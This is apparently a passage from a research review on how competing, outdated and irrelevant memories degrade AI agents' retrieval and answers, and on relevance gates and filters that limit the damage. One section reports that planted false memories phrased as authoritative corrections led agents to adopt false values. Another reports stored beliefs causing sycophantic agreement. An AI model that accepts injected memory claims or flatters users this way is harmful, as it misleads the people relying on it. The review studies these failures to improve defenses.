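Repeated and conflicting memories did far more harm than the same number of unrelated ones, and most of the harm came from the first few. With keyword search, two repetitions of the old preference lowered success from 84% to 50%, and six more made no further difference. This resembles the fan effect, in which the first competitors do the most harm. The limit of three memories may also explain it, because once a few repetitions fill those places, more of them can't do much more damage.

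The 18-point loss with dense search shows that unrelated memories aren't always harmless. The loss affected only nine of 50 scenarios, but another study provides some support. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MINTEVAL*, inserted sentences between simple facts about who is where. An ordinary search system did worse when these sentences came from novels than when they resembled the facts, because it retrieved the novel sentences more often, even though they would look irrelevant to a person.

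In a separate experiment, Ding and colleagues added noise to grow the store from 3 memories to 135. Average success at using valid updates fell only slightly, from 51% to 46%, with ups and downs along the way. With keyword search, success ended about where it began, at 53%, while with dense search it fell from 50% to 38%. Each figure is uncertain by about ten points either way, so total size may have done some harm with dense search, but much less than a few repetitions did.

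With eight conflicting memories, keyword search returned the target only 34% of the time, but the model always answered correctly when it did. Dense search returned the target 54% of the time, but the model used it correctly in only 74% of those cases and picked the wrong memory in the rest.

Keyword search can also do worse than dense search. Ding and colleagues took cases from four other datasets, including LongMemEval, and filled each store with up to 135 memories, mostly old values of the fact in question. Success fell by 72 to 94 points with keyword search but by only 4 to 12 points with dense search. Even many direct competitors may do little harm if the search can tell them from the target. In line with this, a small model that learned to mix the two kinds of search did 11 to 61 points better on noisy updates when its training included such competitors.

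### Can crowding predict a collapse?

If similar memories cause the harm, a rise in similarity might warn that an agent is about to fail. Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay (2026) tested this in *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse*, using 805 saved copies of agents' memories made with 13 memory methods. Their main measure was the average cosine similarity over all pairs of stored items. They compared the point where this average began to rise with the point where the agent's accuracy began to fall.

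Average similarity typically changed at the same time as accuracy, so it gave no warning of the decline. But turning points in both measures could be found in only seven series, so this is weak evidence that no warning exists. In 18 series, the distance from each item to its nearest neighbor changed about 50 tasks before accuracy did, but this result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of measures tested. Under a looser definition of decline, crowding among the closest items came before the decline, but so did a rise in the number of items.

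Average similarity is also a poor measure of how strongly memories compete for a cue. In a store of 1,000 memories, ten near-identical ones make up only 45 of the 499,500 pairs, so they hardly change the average, but they could still ruin every answer about the subject they share. A better test would count the close matches for each question, and Gupta and colleagues suggest looking at measures that depend on the query.

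They also ran agents through 5,000 crafting tasks each. Agents whose memory had a size limit showed no collapse. One design had no limit and put its entire memory into every prompt. With gpt-5.4-mini, its success rate on the test tasks fell from 4–8% to zero between tasks 2,000 and 2,250. Over that interval its memory grew from 258,952 tokens to 291,064, past the model's input limit of 272,000, so the model rejected the requests. The drop was small and came from this technical failure rather than from interference.

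### Old values in long histories

Stores of personal facts or project notes accumulate competing values, because every change leaves an old value behind. The MINTEval benchmark by Lee and colleagues covers such histories, including the full revision histories of Wikipedia articles and software projects. The average history has 86 updates. Across six systems, accuracy was 47.5% on questions about the latest value and 21.0% on questions about an earlier one.

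Chattaraj and Raj found the reverse, but their first values were grouped together at the start of the text. A typical MINTEval question is about the version two edits ago, so the system must work out which version that is before looking up the value. Accuracy fell further as more revisions followed the wanted one, but it fell much less when the text and questions included explicit dates. Dates are more distinctive cues, and they seem to help machines as they help people.

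In the Wikipedia histories, the needed evidence reached the model in only 58.3% of cases. The model answered correctly in 33.1%, so it got little more than half right even when it had the evidence. Failed search or poor note-keeping caused more errors than the model's failure to use evidence it had.

In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) compared how ten memory systems change over 50 sessions. The table shows six of them, with results for the older gpt-4o-mini first and the newer gpt-6-luna second. The middle column covers facts that never changed and were still in memory, but competed with similar facts, such as other people's values for the same thing.

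| Memory system | Facts lost from memory | Accuracy lost to similar facts | Changed facts answered with an old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw conversations with plain search | 0%, 0% | 37, 37 points | 57%, 54% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 0%, 0% | 30, 27 points | 70%, 59% |
| MemoryOS | 0%, 0% | 35, 22 points | 87%, 85% |
| SimpleMem | 8%, 0% | 29, 11 points | 43%, 9% |
| Notes the model writes for itself | 76%, 9% | 17, 3 points | 50%, 6% |
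| Notes the model keeps rewriting to fit a limit | 88%, 97% | 16, 17 points | 19%, 4% |

Systems that keep everything lose no facts but often return an old value. Plain search did no better with the newer model, presumably because a model can't use what the search doesn't return. A better model helps a lot when it writes the memory itself. Rewriting notes to fit a size limit removes most old values, but also nearly everything else.

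Most wrong answers gave no sign of a problem. With plain search, gpt-4o-mini rarely answered "I don't know", and as similar facts accumulated, it increasingly gave a value that belonged to a different person.

Zhu and colleagues varied how many times a fact changed in longer histories of 200 sessions. Plain search began to fail once a fact had more versions than one search could return, while self-written notes kept working.

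### Stored, matching or admitted?

"The size of the memory" can mean the number of items stored, the number that match the cue, or the number that enter the model's context. Ghaffari and colleagues' largest experiment helps separate the number stored from the number in context. They tested GPT-4.1 on 100 questions that each needed two paragraphs, and added other paragraphs to bring the total to typically 3,711. In one version the model received all of them, and in the other only the 16 that a keyword search ranked highest.

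| Paragraphs available | Accuracy, reading all | Accuracy, reading 16 | Both needed paragraphs among the 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 66% | 64% | 94% |
| 232 | 65% | 65% | 92% |
| 930 | 59% | 64% | 86% |
| 3,711 | 57% | 59% | 79% |

Accuracy barely changed when the model read 232 paragraphs instead of 29, but with 3,711 it was eight points lower than with 232. Reading only 16 avoided this loss when the search found both needed paragraphs. On those questions, the model got 71% right, compared with 59% when it read everything. But the search missed a needed paragraph more often in the larger collection, which cancelled most of the gain. Reading 192 paragraphs instead of 16 raised accuracy to 64%, although with 100 questions the advantage over reading everything could be chance (p = 0.09). The same trade-off applies to a gate on a growing memory store, where letting through fewer items excludes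 more irrelevant ones but risks missing needed ones.

The size of the memory affects retrieval through the number of items that match a question. Suppose m items match equally well, one of them is the target, and the search returns k items. If m is no larger than k, the search always returns the target. If m is larger, it returns the target only k/m of the time. A search that returns 16 items will always include the target when 10 items match, but only 25% of the time when 64 match. If one memory in a hundred matches a typical question, a store reaches 10 matches at 1,000 memories and 64 at 6,400. A more specific question that matches one memory in a thousand would have only about six matches in the larger store.

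So the number of items that match the cue matters most. Total size matters mainly because larger stores tend to contain more matches. A store can grow a great deal without harm if the new items don't match, as Zahn and Chana's store of 10,000 drug facts did. The psychologists' dispute about list length depends on a similar distinction. If few of the admitted items are competitors, the number admitted matters less than the decoy experiment or the theorem might suggest, but accuracy does start to fall once many hundreds of items are admitted.

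Total size matters directly when the cue is too vague to favor any item, as with the macaron recipe and the nut allergy. Zhu and colleagues found a milder form of this. Systems were less accurate when a user asked for an email to "my gym" than when the user asked for the gym's name. The gap was there from the earliest sessions, and it widened as the history grew in most systems that used a search.

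## Can a relevance check keep irrelevant memories out?

A relevance check can keep most irrelevant memories out of the context, but it also rejects some that the model needs, and it has to reject more of those as the store grows. In *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall*, Chen and Wang (2026) worked out how fast these losses increase for assistants that bring up memories unprompted. At every message, such an assistant looks for the best match in its store and mentions it if the match is good enough. This risks a false alarm when the store holds nothing relevant.

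### Four kinds of gate

A similarity threshold, like the 0.4 cutoff in *CALMem*, is the relevance check that adds the least computation, because the search has already computed the scores. A reranker can filter more carefully because it reads the question and a memory together, so it can pick up details that two separate embeddings lose. A language model can also judge which candidate memories, if any, are relevant. That takes more time and money, but the model can use everything in the text.

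*AMA* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also lets the judge trigger another search when too few of the retrieved memories are relevant. Allowing a second search raised the score on LoCoMo from 0.723 to 0.774. It also gave the model about 45% more text, so the gain may not come from the relevance check.

A system can also decide not to search, as the neural network by Lu and colleagues learned not to retrieve when it already had the facts it needed. In *Self-RAG*, by Asai and colleagues (2024), a language model learned to write special markers that call for a search and grade the results. *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, by Yan and colleagues (2024), used a small separate model to grade the retrieved documents, and a bad grade triggered a web search. Other systems from the same period decided whether to search based on the complexity of the question or the model's confidence in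 its next words.

Since then, researchers have built similar decisions into agents with long-term memory, with mixed success. Chen and Wang cite one 2026 study in which occasional reminders helped an agent more than constant ones, and another in which existing proactive assistants had false alarm rates above 50%. They also point out that the older methods decide only whether the model needs outside knowledge. A model may need knowledge that the store doesn't contain, so a memory gate must also check whether any stored memory is relevant.

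### Why one cutoff can't suit every store

A gate that compares a message with N memories gives irrelevant items N chances to pass. Suppose the store holds nothing relevant and each item passes with probability p, independently of the others. The gate stays silent only if all N items fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^N. To keep the overall false alarm rate at a, the gate must therefore limit each item to

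per-item rate = 1 − (1 − a)^(1/N)

If a is 5%, each item in a store of eight can pass at most 0.64% of the time. In a store of 2,048, the limit falls to 0.0025%, or about once in 40,000 comparisons. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem. Someone who runs enough tests will get a positive result by luck unless each test becomes stricter.

A stricter test also rejects more targets. Suppose the scores of relevant and irrelevant memories follow bell curves of equal width whose averages are three standard deviations apart (d′ = 3). The table shows the cutoff the gate needs, measured in standard deviations above the average irrelevant memory, and the share of targets it still finds. A hit means that the gate returns the right memory.

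| Stored memories | Rate allowed per item | Cutoff needed | Hits if d′ = 3 | Hits if d′ = 2 | False alarms if the cutoff stays at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.64% | 2.5 | 69.0% | 30.8% | 5% |
| 64 | 0.080% | 3.2 | 43.3% | 12.2% | 34% |
| 512 | 0.010% | 3.7 | 23.3% | 4.2% | 96% |
| 2,048 | 0.0025% | 4.1 | 14.4% | 2.0% | almost 100% |

With eight memories, the cutoff is 2.5 and the average target scores 3, so most targets pass. With 2,048 memories, the cutoff is above the average target's score, and only about 15% of targets reach it. A few of those score lower than an irrelevant memory, which leaves 14.4%.

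To restore the hit rate to 69% with 2,048 memories, the gate would need better separation, with a d′ of about 4.6. That is only 1.5 times the earlier value, for a store 256 times as large. The required separation grows roughly with √(2 ln N), like the margin in the attention theorem by Ghaffari and colleagues. As in that theorem, N should count only the memories with a realistic chance of scoring high.

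### A bound that holds for every gate

A gate doesn't have to use a cutoff on the best score. It could combine several scores, or have a language model read the whole store. Chen and Wang prove that any gate with a false alarm rate of a is subject to the limit

hits ≤ a + √( a(1 − a) · χ² / N )

Chi-square (χ²) measures how much relevant memories differ from irrelevant ones. Each memory has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of its text if it were relevant divided by the probability if it were irrelevant. χ² is the average of the squared ratio over irrelevant memories, minus one. It is zero when relevant and irrelevant memories look exactly alike, and it equals e^(d′²) − 1 for the bell curves above. If the store doubles in size, χ² must also double to keep the limit the same.

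With d′ = 3, χ² is about 8,100, so the limit for 2,048 memories is

0.05 + √(0.0475 × 8,100 / 2,048) ≈ 48%

This is much looser than the 14.4% in the table. For eight memories, the formula gives more than 100%, which rules out nothing. But Chen and Wang also prove that, for bell curves of equal width, no gate can do better than a cutoff on the best score, so the table's hit rates are the highest any gate could achieve from those scores.

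The proof assumes that at most one memory is relevant, that it is equally likely to be any of the N memories in the store, and that the memories are independent. Real stores often break these assumptions, which sometimes helps the gate. For example, if the relevant memory is always among the latest 50, the limit depends on 50 rather than N.

The theorem also doesn't determine how large χ² is for real memories. A judge that reads the full text has more information than a similarity score provides, so its χ² can be far larger. If relevant memories have some feature that irrelevant ones never have, χ² can be infinite, and the limit no longer applies. An exact key is such a feature, which fits with Zahn and Chana's finding that exact lookups work however many facts the store holds. The theorem therefore shows that a judge needs better evidence about each memory as the number of memories grows,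 not that judges must fail in large stores.

### Gates on growing stores

To measure the effect, Chen and Wang built stores of different sizes from the LongMemEval and LoCoMo conversations. Each store held either only irrelevant messages or irrelevant messages plus one that contained the answer to a question. The table shows how each gate did on LongMemEval as the store grew from 8 to 2,048 messages. The middle column shows false alarm rates without retuning the gate for the larger store. The last column shows hits with false alarms held at 5%, except for the judge and the cue-swap gate, whose hits were measured at the false alarm rates in the middle column.

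| Gate | False alarms without retuning | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of embeddings | 5% → 87% | 70% → 7% |
| Similarity of keywords | 5% → 99% | 75% → 24% |
| Both, with a cutoff that rises with N | 8% → 66% | 83% → 24% |
| Reranker | 5% → 81% | 80% → 23% |
| Language-model judge | 0.3% → 4% | 37% → 28% |
| Cue-swap gate | 6% → 4% | 83% → 22% |

Fixed similarity thresholds reached false alarm rates of 84% to 100% across two embedding models and two kinds of cue. On LoCoMo, where the largest stores held only 256 items, false alarm rates reached 36% with embeddings and 54% with keywords. These increases are slower than in the bell-curve calculation, but they still make a fixed cutoff useless. The hit rate with embeddings fell faster than calculated. It started near the calculated 69% and ended at 7%, about half the calculated 14.4%.

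The third gate comes from a memory plugin already in use, which does raise its cutoff as the store grows, in proportion to √(2 ln 2N). That would be about right if scores followed a bell curve, but keyword scores don't. Most irrelevant messages share no rare words with the question, but a few share several and score extremely high. In one message store out of 20, the best irrelevant keyword score was above 2.4 with eight messages and above 9.7 with 2,048. For embeddings, the corresponding figures were 2.9 and 5.7, a smaller rise.

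Deciding whether to return any message was harder than choosing which one. With 2,048 messages, the right one had the highest embedding similarity in 44% of stores, but no similarity cutoff gave more than 24% hits. The right message can score higher than everything else in its store and still score lower than the best irrelevant match for another question, so a cutoff low enough to let it through also lets through those irrelevant matches.

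The reranker shows the same difference between ranking and gating. It reordered the 20 closest messages and put the right one first in 58% of the largest stores, compared with 42% for embeddings in the same run. But it was no better as a gate than the plugin's combined score. A reranker that improves the order of results may therefore not produce scores that show when to return nothing.

The judge, Qwen2.5-14B, read the five closest messages and picked one or none. It picked none too often with small stores but had the most hits in the largest ones, although its lead over the cue-swap gate (28% against 22%) could be due to chance. Its false alarms also increased, from 3% to 14% on LoCoMo. In the largest stores, the right message was among the five only 65% of the time, so even a perfect judge could not have found it more often. Qwen2.5-14B is a small model from 2024, and a current model would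 probably make better use of the five candidates.

All these results are for direct questions, but Chen and Wang also tested indirect messages, like those a user might send during an everyday task where a memory would help. With false alarms held at 5%, no similarity score found even 7% of the right memories in the largest stores, and the reranker found 2%. The judge found 15%, but its false alarms rose to 11%. A language model wrote these messages, and some were too vague to bring any memory to mind, so the right memories might be easier to find for real users' messages.

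A memory can help without containing the expected answer, so one person and two language models labelled a sample of the plugin's false alarms for usefulness. By majority vote, 3% were helpful in stores of 64 messages and 12% in stores of 2,048. The person alone judged 9% to 16% helpful. Around half of the false alarms were on the right topic but of no use, so most of the trouble came from competitors rather than random text.

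### A cutoff that adjusts itself

The cue-swap gate avoids a fixed cutoff by comparing the current message with the user's earlier ones. It searches the store with each earlier message and notes the best score each time. It then counts how many of the K earlier messages matched the store at least as well as the current one does, and speaks only if

(1 + that number) / (K + 1) ≤ 5%

With 199 earlier messages, the gate lets a memory through only if at most nine of them match as well as the current one. As the store grows, the earlier messages also get better accidental matches, so the standard rises without manual tuning. The gate needs at least 19 earlier messages before it can let anything through, because with fewer the fraction can't get as low as 5%.

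Chen and Wang prove that the false alarm rate stays at or below 5% if the current message and the earlier ones are interchangeable, meaning their order carries no information about their scores. On LongMemEval, the measured rate was between 2.6% and 5.9% at every store size. When they replayed whole histories in date order, the gate let memories through for 6% to 8% of the messages that opened a new session, once the store held about 20 messages. In the largest stores, the plugin let memories through for 57% of these messages, and the fixed thresholds did for 78% to 87%.

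The gate limits false alarms but doesn't make relevant memories easier to distinguish from irrelevant ones. At the end of those histories, it found the right memory for 20% of direct questions and 2% of indirect messages. The plugin found the right memory for 45% and 22%, but it returned memories most of the time.

Even a false alarm rate of 5% can be high for an assistant that speaks unprompted. Suppose a relevant memory exists for 50 of every 1,000 messages. With the cue-swap gate's rates for 2,048 memories, the assistant would bring up the right memory in about 11 of those 50 messages and an irrelevant one in about 40 of the other 950.

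The 5% guarantee fails when the comparison messages differ from the current one. LoCoMo questions name the speakers, and so does every stored message. Comparison questions from other conversations contain the wrong names and match the store poorly, so the current question seems to match unusually well. With these questions, false alarms rose to between 8% and 10%. Comparison questions from the same conversation made the gate too strict, because many of them had their own answers in the store and scored high. False alarms fell to between 0.6% and 3.1%, but hits in stores of 256 items also fell to 3.5%, compared with 13% for a threshold tuned on labelled examples.

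The gate did worst on TriggerBench, where a user states a constraint and later sends a message that seems harmless unless the constraint is remembered. When its comparison messages came from other conversations, the gate brought up a memory in 16% to 37% of cases from which Chen and Wang had removed the constraint. A tuned similarity threshold kept such false alarms near 4% but found only 5% to 9% of the constraints, much as search rarely found the nut allergy in the tests by Li and colleagues. The threshold also let a memory through in 14% to 17% of cases where the constraint no longer applied, because similarity reflects what a memory is about, and an outdated memory is about the same thing as a current one.

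### Fewer leaks, fewer helpful memories

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both sides of the trade-off in very small stores of 4 to 16 memories about an invented user. In one case, the user nearly drowned years ago and is afraid of deep water. When the user asks for good documentaries on deep-sea exploration, models bring up the phobia. Pulipaka and colleagues call this cross-domain leakage. They also tested questions that a model should use a memory to answer, and questions on which a stored belief may lead it to agree with the user (sycophancy).

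The researchers first gave five models all the memories, then only those above a similarity cutoff, and finally only those that a second language model, GPT-OSS-20B, selected. The table shows average failure rates.

| Failure | All memories | Similarity of at least 0.6 | All memories (judge test) | Selected by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant memory affects the answer | 50% | 0% | 50% | 31% |
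| The answer doesn't make full use of helpful memories | 20% | 97% | 19% | 27% |

The 0.6 cutoff eliminated leakage by blocking almost all memories. Lower cutoffs leaked more but lost fewer helpful memories. The 0.6 value is specific to this embedding model, so designers can't simply copy a cutoff from one system to another.

The judge made a better tradeoff, reducing leakage by 19 points while increasing failures to use helpful memories by 8 points. But it hardly reduced sycophancy, which the strict cutoff lowered from 88% to 14%. Stored beliefs that lead the model to agree with the user are often on the subject of the question, so a judge can reasonably rate them as relevant even when they are misleading.

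The leakage rates overstate how often leakage would happen in normal use. Pulipaka and colleagues searched for cases that make models fail, and counted a leakage case as a failure if any of three answers went wrong. They judged each helpful-memory case on a single answer. These choices don't affect the direction of the trade-off between preventing leakage and using helpful memories, but they probably affect how much of one is lost for a given gain in the other.

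### Gates that learn from examples

Designers can train a gate for its specific task instead of setting a cutoff on a general similarity score. In *Sieve and Sage*, Won, An and Lee (2026) trained a small classifier to recognize sets of documents in which one contradicts the right answer. On astronomy questions, it flagged about 94% of the contradictory sets and wrongly flagged about 4% of the others. In signal detection terms, these rates correspond to a d′ of about 3.3.

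The classifier may do less well outside the laboratory. A language model wrote the contradictory documents, and real contradictions may be less clear. Won and colleagues also trained the system on sets of five documents, and with three or seven documents its overall accuracy fell from about 80% to between 66% and 68%. Overall accuracy is also a generous measure, because the system refuses to answer when the classifier flags a set, and the refusal counts as correct even though the right answer is among the documents. The results show that the classifier detects contradictions like those it was trained on, but not that users get more right answers.

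*FocusMem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a gate for agents that operate websites. The agent retrieves three records of earlier tasks at each step, and the gate can block any of them. Adding the gate raised success on 200 shopping tasks from 54.5% to 59.0%, a difference of nine tasks that could be due to chance. The benefit was clearer when the researchers replaced all three records with irrelevant ones. On two sets of 100 tasks, the agent's success rate was 9 to 11 percentage points higher with the gate than without it.

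The gate admitted 86% of the records the agent had originally retrieved and 35% of the irrelevant records that replaced them. Its d′ was only about 1.5 if all the original records were useful, and higher if the gate was right to block some of them. If a step has three irrelevant records and each independently has a 35% chance of passing, at least one gets through about 73% of the time. The replacements came from unrelated tasks, the kind of record the gate had learned to reject, so similar but misleading records would probably get through more often.

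A relevance check's effect is hard to detect when the check is one part of a larger memory system. *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) compared such a system for software agents with a plain record of past events. The agents passed 95 of 180 tests with the system and 89 with the plain record, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.518).

### How many misses can a gate afford?

A gate improves answers only if the harm it prevents outweighs the targets it loses. For questions whose target is in the store, let m be the probability that the gate rejects it. Then

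accuracy = (1 − m) × accuracy on the smaller set + m × accuracy without the target

For example, keeping 16 of the 3,711 paragraphs in the experiment by Ghaffari and colleagues lost a needed one in 21% of cases. Accuracy was about 14% on those questions and 71% on the rest, which gives

0.79 × 71% + 0.21 × 14% ≈ 59%

That is only two points more than the model scored when it read everything.

Setting the accuracy with the gate equal to the accuracy without it gives the highest miss rate at which the gate is still worth having:

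highest m = (smaller set − everything) / (smaller set − without the target)

Each term on the right is an accuracy. Won and colleagues measured all three for an ordinary language model, keeping the questions the same and changing one document at a time. The last column applies the formula to a gate that always removes the contradictory document.

| Questions | Number | Target, no contradiction | Target and a contradiction | No target | Highest useful miss rate |
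|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 327 | 32.4% | 24.5% | 0% | 25% |
| WebQ (web questions) | 264 | 24.2% | 20.5% | 0.8% | 16% |
| MedQA (medical questions) | 57 | 35.1% | 22.8% | 14.0% | 58% |

On the medical questions, the contradiction does a lot of harm and the model can answer some questions without the target, so a gate could lose more than half of the targets and still break even, though that figure is very rough because there were only 57 questions. On WebQ, the contradiction does less harm and the model rarely answers correctly without the target, so the gate can lose only about one target in six. The break-even point is lower still for gates that miss some contradictions. On Natural Questions, a gate that removes the contradiction only half the time breaks even when it loses about 14% of the targets, compared with 25% for a gate that always removes it.

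A gate can't improve accuracy much if the model already ignores distractors well. Suppose a model scores 90% with the target alone, 88% with the target among distractors and 20% without the target. A gate then lowers accuracy if it misses more than about 3% of the targets. Every gate that Chen and Wang held to about 5% false alarms in a store of 2,048 messages missed at least 72% of them. Such a strict gate may suit an assistant that should rarely interrupt, but it would make this model's answers much worse.

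## What else reduces the harm?

Besides checking memories at retrieval, designers can keep unreliable items out of the store, give the search better cues, clear old text from the context, or train the model to ignore distractors. Each approach has worked in at least one test, but many of the tests were small or artificial.

### Keeping items out of the store

A gate can check each item once, when it enters the store, instead of rechecking it for every question. The gate in Zahn and Chana's *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) combines three scores: the reputation of the item's source, a reliability label for that type of source (such as whether it is peer-reviewed), and the item's novelty, which is one minus its highest cosine similarity to anything already stored. The gate admits items whose weighted total is above a cutoff and sends the rest to an archive that ordinary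 searches don't read.

Zahn and Chana compared this gate with a critic at retrieval, modelled on Self-RAG. The critic uses Claude to score each retrieved passage before answering. The table shows accuracy when there are eight wrong facts for every right one.

| Type of fact | No filter | Critic at retrieval | Gate at storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, with very confusing distractors | 0% | 0% | 100% |
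| Invented drug measurements | 32.0% | 80.2% | 96.6% |
| Claims from recent research papers | 45.2% | 83.2% | 93.6% |
| Wikipedia facts | 72.6% | 95.9% | 97.7% |

The critic's score of zero in the top row probably comes from the size of the search. It was still at 100% with six wrong facts per right one. A question then has seven matching items, which all fit among the eight passages that the search returns. With eight wrong facts there are nine matching items, so the right one drops out if all the wrong ones score higher. Returning nine passages might have been enough to rescue the critic. That row also comes from a single run at each ratio, with very few questions. (One of its other scores is 16.7%, or one in six.)

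The gate takes less compute when people query the store often. Scoring eight passages and then answering takes nine model calls per question, while answering from a gated store takes one.

Much of the gate's success depends on information about which sources to trust. In the synthetic test, right facts came from reputable sources and wrong ones from disreputable sources. The reliability label alone gave 100% accuracy and reputation alone gave 94%, but novelty alone gave only 58%. Removing the reliability label on the Wikipedia facts lowered accuracy only from 97.8% to 96.4%, and Zahn and Chana argue from this that the gate doesn't need such convenient labels. But the gate could still use reputation, which is also information about the source, and they report no Wikipedia result for novelty alone. When they made 5% of the trusted sources wrong, accuracy on a synthetic test fell from 98% to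 78%, and with 20% wrong it fell to 52%.

The distractors in these tests were false statements, so the results provide little evidence about true memories that are merely irrelevant. In *PersistBench*, the memory that the user fears deep water would pass the gate because it comes from the user, who is presumably a trusted source. Scoring novelty could even work against useful updates, because a new address differs from the old one by only a few words and so scores as less novel than an unrelated remark. Zahn and Chana handle updates separately, by linking the new value to the old one and moving the old one to the archive. In a test of 50 concepts with three versions each, their system could report every earlier version, while a system that overwrote old values could report none.

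They also expanded a store from 250 drug facts to 2,500, keeping four wrong facts for every right one. Without a gate, accuracy fell only from 68% to 63%, which is more evidence that the number of competitors per question matters more than total size. With the gate, accuracy fell from 100% to 97%.

The model can also create false memories itself. For example, it might write in its notes that Alice graduated in 2015 when the conversation says 2012. A gate that selects useful notes can't catch this error, because the false note is as new and relevant as the true one would be. In *ConsistencyGate*, Zhang and Li (2026) instead have the model rate from 0 to 1 how strongly the source text supports each note. They repeat the rating five times and store the note if the average is at least 0.7.

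To test this, the researchers paired every true fact with an altered version, so half of the facts were false. The last column of the table is derived from the other two columns.

| Test and model | Share of admitted facts that are false | True facts admitted | False facts admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic texts, Qwen2.5-32B | 1.2% | 100% | 1% |
| Conversations about personal details, Qwen2.5-32B | 36.7% | 93% | 54% |
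| Long conversations, Qwen2.5-32B | 34.1% | 58% | 30% |
| Long conversations, Llama-3.3-70B | 19.0% | 68% | 16% |

The gate fails in opposite ways in Qwen's two results on real conversations, although they look similar in the first column. In one, it lets through more than half of the false personal details, while in the other, on long conversations, it rejects 42% of the true facts, often because people only implied them or spread them over many messages.

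The starting rate of 50% also makes the gate look more useful than it might be in practice. If only 5 of every 100 notes were false, then at Qwen's rates on long conversations, the gate would block three or four false notes and about 40 true ones. Zhang and Li's test doesn't show the effect of losing those true notes, because they put the true facts into memory beforehand so that the model could always find them. In use, a rejected note would be gone. The five ratings take about a third of a second per note. A version with a single rating takes less than a tenth as long but does worse on long conversations.

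Any filter on what gets stored must run before anyone knows what the user will ask later. A remark about a nut allergy may look unimportant until the user asks for a macaron recipe months later. Archiving such remarks helps only if something prompts the system to search the archive.

### Giving the search better cues

Keyword search and embedding search often fail on different items, so many systems mix their scores:

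score = α · (word score) + (1 − α) · (embedding score)

Here α is the weight on words. Research on human memory suggests that mixing should help only if it favors the target over its competitors, and a calculation with invented scores shows that mixing can help or hurt.

| Case | Item | Word score | Embedding score | Mixed score (α = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question names a date that only the target has | Target | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
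| | Competitor | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| An old preference repeats the question's words | Target | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| | Competitor | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

When the date distinguishes the target, embeddings alone rank the competitor first, and adding keyword matching corrects the order. But when the old preference repeats the question's words, adding keyword matching introduces an error that embeddings alone avoid. Zahn and Chana's near-identical drug facts were like the first case, since giving weight to exact terms put the right fact first every time. The repeated travel preferences in Ding and colleagues' tests were closer to the second, at least for keyword search.

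Ding and colleagues therefore trained a selector to choose α separately for each question. It consists of 300 decision trees that vote among five values from 0 to 1. Their inputs include how far ahead the top result is, how many near-duplicates there are, and how well the two kinds of search agree, but not which memory is right.

Training on interference cases, in which old values of a fact compete with the current one, greatly improved the selector. On updates with such competitors, the share of right answers rose from 38.6% to 68.6% for the travel plans and from 88.6% to 100% for cases from LongMemEval, mainly because the memory with the current value was more often among the three retrieved. On three of the five datasets, that memory was hardly more likely than before to rank above its competitors (a gain of 0 to 1.4 points), and the competitors usually still entered the context. The selector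 therefore mostly fixes search failures, and the model must still choose between old and new values.

Much of the gain may have a simpler explanation. In four of these datasets, old values hurt keyword search far more than embedding search. A selector that had never seen such cases may have relied on keywords too often. If so, embedding search alone might do nearly as well.

How well the selector works also depends on the embedding model. With the model it was trained on, it put the target ahead of the competitors 14 points more often than a fixed mixture did. With three other models, it did 0.3 to 5.3 points worse than the fixed mixture. Retraining it for each model gave gains of 15.0, 2.2 and 0.3 points.

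Dates and source labels are a more direct way to make a cue distinctive, because they can separate two memories that are otherwise almost identical. Explicit dates helped in the MINTEVAL tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol stopped making errors on its parcel logs when the irrelevant operations were marked as cancelled. But a label can improve a search only if the search reads it. The basic searches that Ding and colleagues tested read only the text of each memory, so a date stored in a separate field has no effect on them.

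Labels inside the text can also mislead. Ding and colleagues added false memories worded in different ways. When the false value appeared as a recent passing mention, the agent accepted it at most 2% of the time. When the memory presented the value as a lasting update, the agent accepted it 23% of the time with keyword search and 12% with embedding search. Wording it as an authoritative correction raised these rates to 26% and 14%. Having the memory system assign labels is probably safer than trusting claims of authority written in the memories.

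### Clearing old text from the context

Agents that search repeatedly accumulate results from earlier steps, many of which they no longer need. In *Test-Time Strategies for More Efficient and Accurate Agentic RAG*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two methods, separately and together, on Search-R1, an agent that alternates between reasoning and searching. One method removed documents the agent had already seen, and the other used another model to adapt new passages to the agent's current reasoning. Adapting the passages with GPT-4.1-mini worked best, improving exact-match accuracy by 5.6% on samples of 500 questions without retraining. However, it requires extra model calls. Removing repeated documents as well brought no further gain.

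Hiding old search results takes less computation. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* tested this on models from 4 billion to 284 billion parameters and found that the benefit depends on both the model and the search system. Agents of intermediate strength gained the most. One possible reason is that weaker agents still need to reread what they found, while the strongest can ignore irrelevant results.

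Removing earlier text seems more reliable than summarizing it. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes an experiment in which Coleman and colleagues gave Vicuna-13B, an older open model, a growing series of short stories with questions. Accuracy fell from 100% with one story to about 75% with eight. Summarizing the earlier stories didn't prevent the decline, but keeping only a fixed number of recent ones could stop it. Cue overload could explain the difference, since a summary shortens the text but may keep all the competing facts. The drawback of removal is that the model can't answer questions about the removed stories.

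Xie tries to suppress only the values that newer ones have replaced, and compares this to memory consolidation during sleep. The model marks an entry as replaced when a later entry seems to be about the same thing. A small network then gives each entry a retention score r between 0 and 1, and the model adds 5 · ln(r) to the entry's attention score. This multiplies the entry's weight by r⁵ before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. With r = 0.01, the factor is one ten-billionth, so the old value stays in memory but gets practically no attention.

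In a model with fewer than a million parameters, this gave 97% accuracy when a key had ten successive values, while five other ways of managing the same memory stayed below 18%. But the ordinary model's failure with ten values is weak evidence about interference, because it had evidently not learned the basic task. With only one value, and therefore no interference, it was right 8% of the time, compared with 82.5% for Xie's.

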